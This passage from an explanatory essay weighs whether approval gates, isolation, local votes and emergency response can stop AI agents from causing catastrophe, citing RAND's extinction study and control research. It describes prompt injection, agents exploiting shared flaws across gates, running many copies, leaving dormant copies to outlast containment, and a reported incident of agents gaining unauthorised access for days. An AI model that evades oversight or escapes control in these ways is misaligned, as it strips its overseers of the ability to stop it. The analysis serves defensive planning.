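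Ramp concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The figures fit that conclusion but don't prove it. An agent that works unattended for five hours on a Tuesday counts as weekday use, and the amount of Sunday work can increase even as its share falls, because total use is growing fast. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between buying AI and reorganizing around it, and the records suggest that firms have done the first much faster than the second.

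### Voters against data centres

Voters can withhold agreement from a whole industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reports that they sided against the data centres in nearly every one. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents' reasons included electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

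A vote takes place on a fixed date no matter how fast anyone thinks, and a company can't reverse a defeat by writing better code. But a town can refuse only what happens within its borders. A company that loses there keeps its existing data centres and can look for another site, in the same state or another country. The measures therefore delay companies and add to their costs. Both effects could become serious if refusals spread to most places with enough spare electricity, because power stations are harder to move than building plans.

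Voters might also change their minds, and AI persuasion could matter more here than at the company's gate because a campaign doesn't have to convince any particular person. If a town rejects a data centre by 52% to 48%, the campaign only needs to win over a little more than one voter in 50 to reverse the result.

### When owners open the gates themselves

All these barriers last only as long as somebody wants to keep them. If a company gives an agent the second engineer's login, or drops approvals because they take too long, the agent doesn't need to deceive that engineer. Luuk acknowledges that firms face commercial pressure to give agents broad powers and to weaken gates that cause delay.

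Luuk's simulations show how strong that pressure could be. In the digital setting, removing the gates cuts the less skilled agent's time by 38%, from 146 units to 90.3, and the better agent's time by 80%, from 51.5 to 10.5. Gates therefore slow a more capable agent proportionally more, which also gives its owner more reason to remove them.

People also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has clicked "yes" 50 times in a morning is unlikely to study the next request. Willison calls this confirmation fatigue, and thinks an automatic mode, in which software decides which actions to stop, is better than constantly asking a tired human. As with Claudius and its AI manager, one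 model then checks another, so it matters whether both miss the same problems.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them had apparently switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. That can work while a programmer is at a desk, but it offers no protection if the agent keeps running after the programmer leaves.

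Some products give AI agents very broad access from the start. Andon Labs has opened the platform behind its experiments to other firms, though with a waiting list, and it gives agents email, a phone, banking and a browser. Anyone who deceives such an agent can use all the access its owner gave it. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. If a company lets an agent handle its engineers' email and approve downloads, a competitor may be able to get its designs by sending an email that deceives the agent.

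Owners can usually revoke the access they give an AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't mean people have lost control, as long as they can realistically reverse the arrangement. Reversing it becomes harder as staff forget how to do the work or leave. A company that has replaced its whole night shift with an agent can still cancel the agent's login, but it may then have nobody to run the plant until morning.

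Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions takes much less work than requiring it for every action. In the same usage data, only about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would produce about eight approval requests, few enough for someone to read properly. The company would have to decide carefully which actions count as irreversible. Copying a file may look harmless because it changes nothing on the server, but nobody can undo it once the copy has reached a competitor.

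## Whether separate barriers add up to a limit

The company with the unreleased design can put several barriers in a thief's way, such as a network defence, encryption and a second engineer. Each sometimes fails. How well they protect the design together depends on whether they fail at the same time and how many ways around them the thief can find.

### Three gates and a shared flaw

Suppose an agent must pass three gates and gets past each one 30% of the time. If getting past one gate doesn't make the next any easier or harder, the agent gets past all three 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. A 32-step attack usually fails for the same reason when each step is slightly unreliable. Three poor gates can therefore make a fairly good barrier. The calculation also assumes that the agent has only one attempt and can't go around any gate.

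That last assumption often fails in practice. Suppose that 20% of the time a single flaw opens all three gates, perhaps because one administrator's account controls them all. The rest of the time the gates work as before. The agent now succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%. Nearly all of this comes from the shared flaw, so adding ten more gates under the same account would only lower the figure to about 20%.

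Testing the gates one at a time may not reveal a flaw they share. If the shared flaw opens all three gates 20% of the time, and each gate otherwise fails independently 12.5% of the time, each gate will fail 30% of its individual tests. A company that multiplied the three failure rates would expect a thief to succeed 2.7% of the time, when the true figure is about 20%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument about techniques for giving AI systems safe goals. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, using ten is no better than using one. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others. The same is true of gates. If the company replaces one of its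 three gates with one that lets agents through 60% of the time but doesn't have the shared flaw, the overall risk falls from 22% to about 16%, even though the new gate is weaker on its own.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks may fail together if they share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption. OpenAI's sandboxes had this problem in 2026, when many supposedly separate test runs used one credential for the package store. Relying on one AI model for several jobs could create the same problem. If a company uses the same model to write its software, monitor its network and approve its downloads, an attacker who finds a weakness in that model may be able to exploit it in all three places.

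### Ten ways in

An attacker may also have several routes to choose from. Suppose there are ten, each with three independent gates and a 2.7% chance of getting the attacker through all three. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.973^10, or about 24%. This assumes that the routes have nothing in common, that the attacker can try them all and that a failed attempt doesn't lock it out. Real routes usually overlap and failures may raise an alarm, both of which help the defender. But a large company may have far more than ten routes.

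A strong gate reduces risk most where all the routes meet. Cutting an agent's chance of passing one gate on one route from 30% to 3% lowers the overall risk only from 24% to 22%. If instead the last gate on every route is the same physical key, and an agent has a single 3% chance of getting past it, the overall risk falls below 2%. The company then has to protect that gate especially well, because a flaw there would affect every route.

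### What a fast catastrophe would require

Luuk uses a chain of six conditions to analyse how a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe quickly, which means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It already knows enough to cause a catastrophe, or it doesn't.
- **T3:** If it doesn't, it learns the rest quickly.
- **T4:** It quickly turns its knowledge into enough access to cause the catastrophe.
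- **T5:** With that knowledge and access, it is able to act.
- **T6:** It quickly uses this ability to do harm.

Either answer to T2 can lead to catastrophe. T5 adds little uncertainty because Luuk assumes that an agent with enough knowledge and access can act immediately. That leaves four uncertain questions: whether the agent exists, whether it has the knowledge or can get it quickly, whether it can gain access quickly, and whether it will do harm.

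The four answers may not be independent, because a more capable agent would probably both learn faster and gain access faster. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent could therefore understate the chance that all four are yes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each answer had an even chance of being yes, independently of the others, all four would be yes about 6% of the time. If the agent has an even chance of existing, and each of the other three answers is 90% likely to be yes if it does, the figure is 36%. Luuk doesn't estimate any of these probabilities.

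The six conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also happen without them. Luuk mentions accidents and routes that take months or years. Breaking one link therefore doesn't prevent every catastrophe. The chain also depends on an agent keeping its access long enough to use it, so defenders can break the chain by revoking access quickly.

### Three routes through the conditions

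An AI agent could try to use a dangerous system that already exists but is restricted to a few authorised users, such as a control room that can switch off a country's electricity. The agent would need little new knowledge, so slow experiments and scarce research hardware would hardly delay it. Whether it succeeded would depend almost entirely on how well authorisation was enforced and how well the control room was isolated.

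Intelligence may matter little on this route. When Luuk's simulated agents began with most of the discoveries and faced no useless hypotheses, an agent that chose almost at random took only about twice as long as a highly capable one. A fairly simple system could therefore be dangerous if the remaining steps were obvious and the gate was weak.

A route that needs new physical technology faces the most barriers. The agent has to run experiments, obtain equipment and get people or robots to do the work, and each test may take weeks. Luuk argues that T3 then fails, so this route can't be fast. One objection is that existing human knowledge may already be enough, and that only the intelligence to combine it is missing. Luuk replies that access would then be the agent's main remaining obstacle, so gates would matter even more. Published knowledge also often omits details that people learn only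 by doing, which is one reason most beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed despite having full internet access.

The case for limits is weakest when an AI system can both find the knowledge it needs and use it to gain access entirely on computers. Trials take seconds and many copies can work at once, so most physical friction disappears. The remaining barriers are largely network defences and isolation, which capable agents got past in 2026, and encryption, which an agent can sometimes avoid by stealing a key. A person can still stop an agent by refusing approval, if the owner has kept that requirement.

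To cause a catastrophe by digital means, an agent needs a target whose failure would do enormous harm, that it can reach over a network, and that will act on a command without separate approval. People decide how many such targets exist. For example, they can require a physical key for a power grid's main controls without slowing down the millions of harmless programs that run elsewhere.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

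In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to refute it, asking only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

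The team examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** An AI system would need authority over nuclear decisions, unauthorised control of the weapons, or the ability to deceive those who control them. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.
- **Disease.** An AI system would need to develop and spread a pathogen and then reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.
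- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** An AI system would need to organise the large-scale production of very powerful greenhouse gases and hide it from international monitoring.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. It called the heating scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute. The report noted that combining methods would make extinction more likely, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

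The team judges that an AI system would need four things to succeed in any scenario: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible.

The need for human maintenance is currently a strong barrier. People run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips, so an AI system that killed them would soon stop working, probably before it had reached the last survivors. The barrier will weaken as robots take over more of this work. Robot production has been doubling about every three years. At that rate the shift will probably take many years, but a rapid industrial expansion could make it much quicker.

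### Harm that falls short of extinction

Much of the difficulty in the RAND study comes from having to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki consider two other outcomes that would permanently damage humanity's future. In one, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In the other, people may prosper, but they have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going.

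Permanent disempowerment could happen gradually. Organisations might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until people lacked the skills and institutions to take the decisions back. Barriers against intruders would offer little protection, because the organisations would have granted the access themselves.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk into two parts. If *P*(*C*) is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *Q* is the probability that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes, the total probability of a permanent outcome is

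*P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent outcome without such a catastrophe).

For example, if the catastrophe has a probability of 5% and *Q* is 90%, the first term is 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe has a probability of 1%, the total is 1.5%, and an analyst who studied only disasters would miss two-thirds of it. (Again, these numbers are invented.)

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that superhuman intelligence alone doesn't make a system dangerous. Its effects depend on how independently it acts, what resources it can use, what authority people have given it and how it interacts with other systems. An AI system might not need to stay active, because in a fragile network of power, communications and payments, one action could start failures that spread by themselves. They add that anyone who claims this could happen must show how the failures would spread and why the safeguards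 wouldn't stop them.

Current AI systems probably lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged them incapable of it. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out before the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents gained access to real systems and kept working for days. The incident weakens the judgement about access most. It weakens the judgement about resisting shutdown less, since OpenAI stopped the agents once its staff understood what was happening.

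### Missed routes, patience and many copies

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND's study gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair criticism, since a superintelligent system might find a method that nobody has considered, and several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. But some of the obstacles RAND identified apply to every method, such as how widely people are dispersed and an AI system's need for electricity.

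The group's stronger objection is that an AI system could take control without killing everyone, then cause extinction by any means and over any period. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's population. The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extinction, but the Dutch were also facing an invading army, and the occupation ended five years later because other countries had kept fighting. To keep control permanently, an AI system would have to prevent any such rescue.

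A commenter on the essay adds that after taking control an AI system would be in "no hurry", because it could have billions of years for its plans. Before it has control, waiting is riskier. Suppose an agent tries a route once a month, with a 2.7% chance of success each time. If nobody notices its failures, it has a better than even chance of succeeding within 26 months. If each failure carries a 20% chance of getting it permanently shut out, its overall chance is only about 12%, however many times it tries. Its owner may also replace it with a newer model long before 26 months pass.

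Running many copies of a model at once could let one succeed before an alarm stops it. If 26 copies each made one independent attempt, at least one would succeed about 51% of the time. But copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so 26 copies usually amount to fewer than 26 independent attempts. They also need hardware and attract attention. If each failure has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, 25 failures are almost certain to set off at least one, though the defender still has to respond before the successful copy finishes.

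### When a delay counts as a limit

A delay usually works as a limit only if someone uses it to stop the attempt. If *D* is the time the agent needs, including the delay, the defender must have

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < *D*.

The Hugging Face attack shows how long a barrier may need to delay AI agents. OpenAI began stopping its tests about eight days after the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had noticed no sooner, agents delayed by a week would still have reached Hugging Face before OpenAI responded. With an alarm that led to action within an hour, a delay of slightly more than an hour could have been enough to keep them out.

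Systems for detecting AI loss-of-control incidents and deciding when to respond are currently weak. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and developers had no agreed warning signs and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. Responders may also need time to identify the attacker. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that identifying who was behind it was key to shaping the international response.

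Some incidents may move too fast for people to make any decision. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents in which interactions between AI systems get out of control, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. A breaker removes most of the delay from deciding, but it will sometimes stop harmless activity. Operators will therefore be tempted to make it less sensitive or switch it off, just as owners are tempted to remove slow approval gates.

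An intelligent opponent is harder to stop because it may prepare for being stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when people lift the restrictions. Responders therefore have to remove the threat while containment lasts, or they will only have delayed it. This could be very difficult if the copies are spread across many countries.

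The last resorts could also do serious damage, even if they worked. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and deploying a specialised AI system against the rogue one. Any of these might fail. Officials would probably hesitate to use them on an uncertain warning, leaving even less time to act.

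Preparation can make a delay more useful by reducing the disruption that acting early would cause. Gruetzemacher recommends backup food, medicine and power supplies so that leaders can shut down infrastructure in an emergency. For example, a city that can run its water pumps by hand for a week can disconnect the software at the first credible warning. Without that backup, it may wait for proof, which may come only after the agent has finished.
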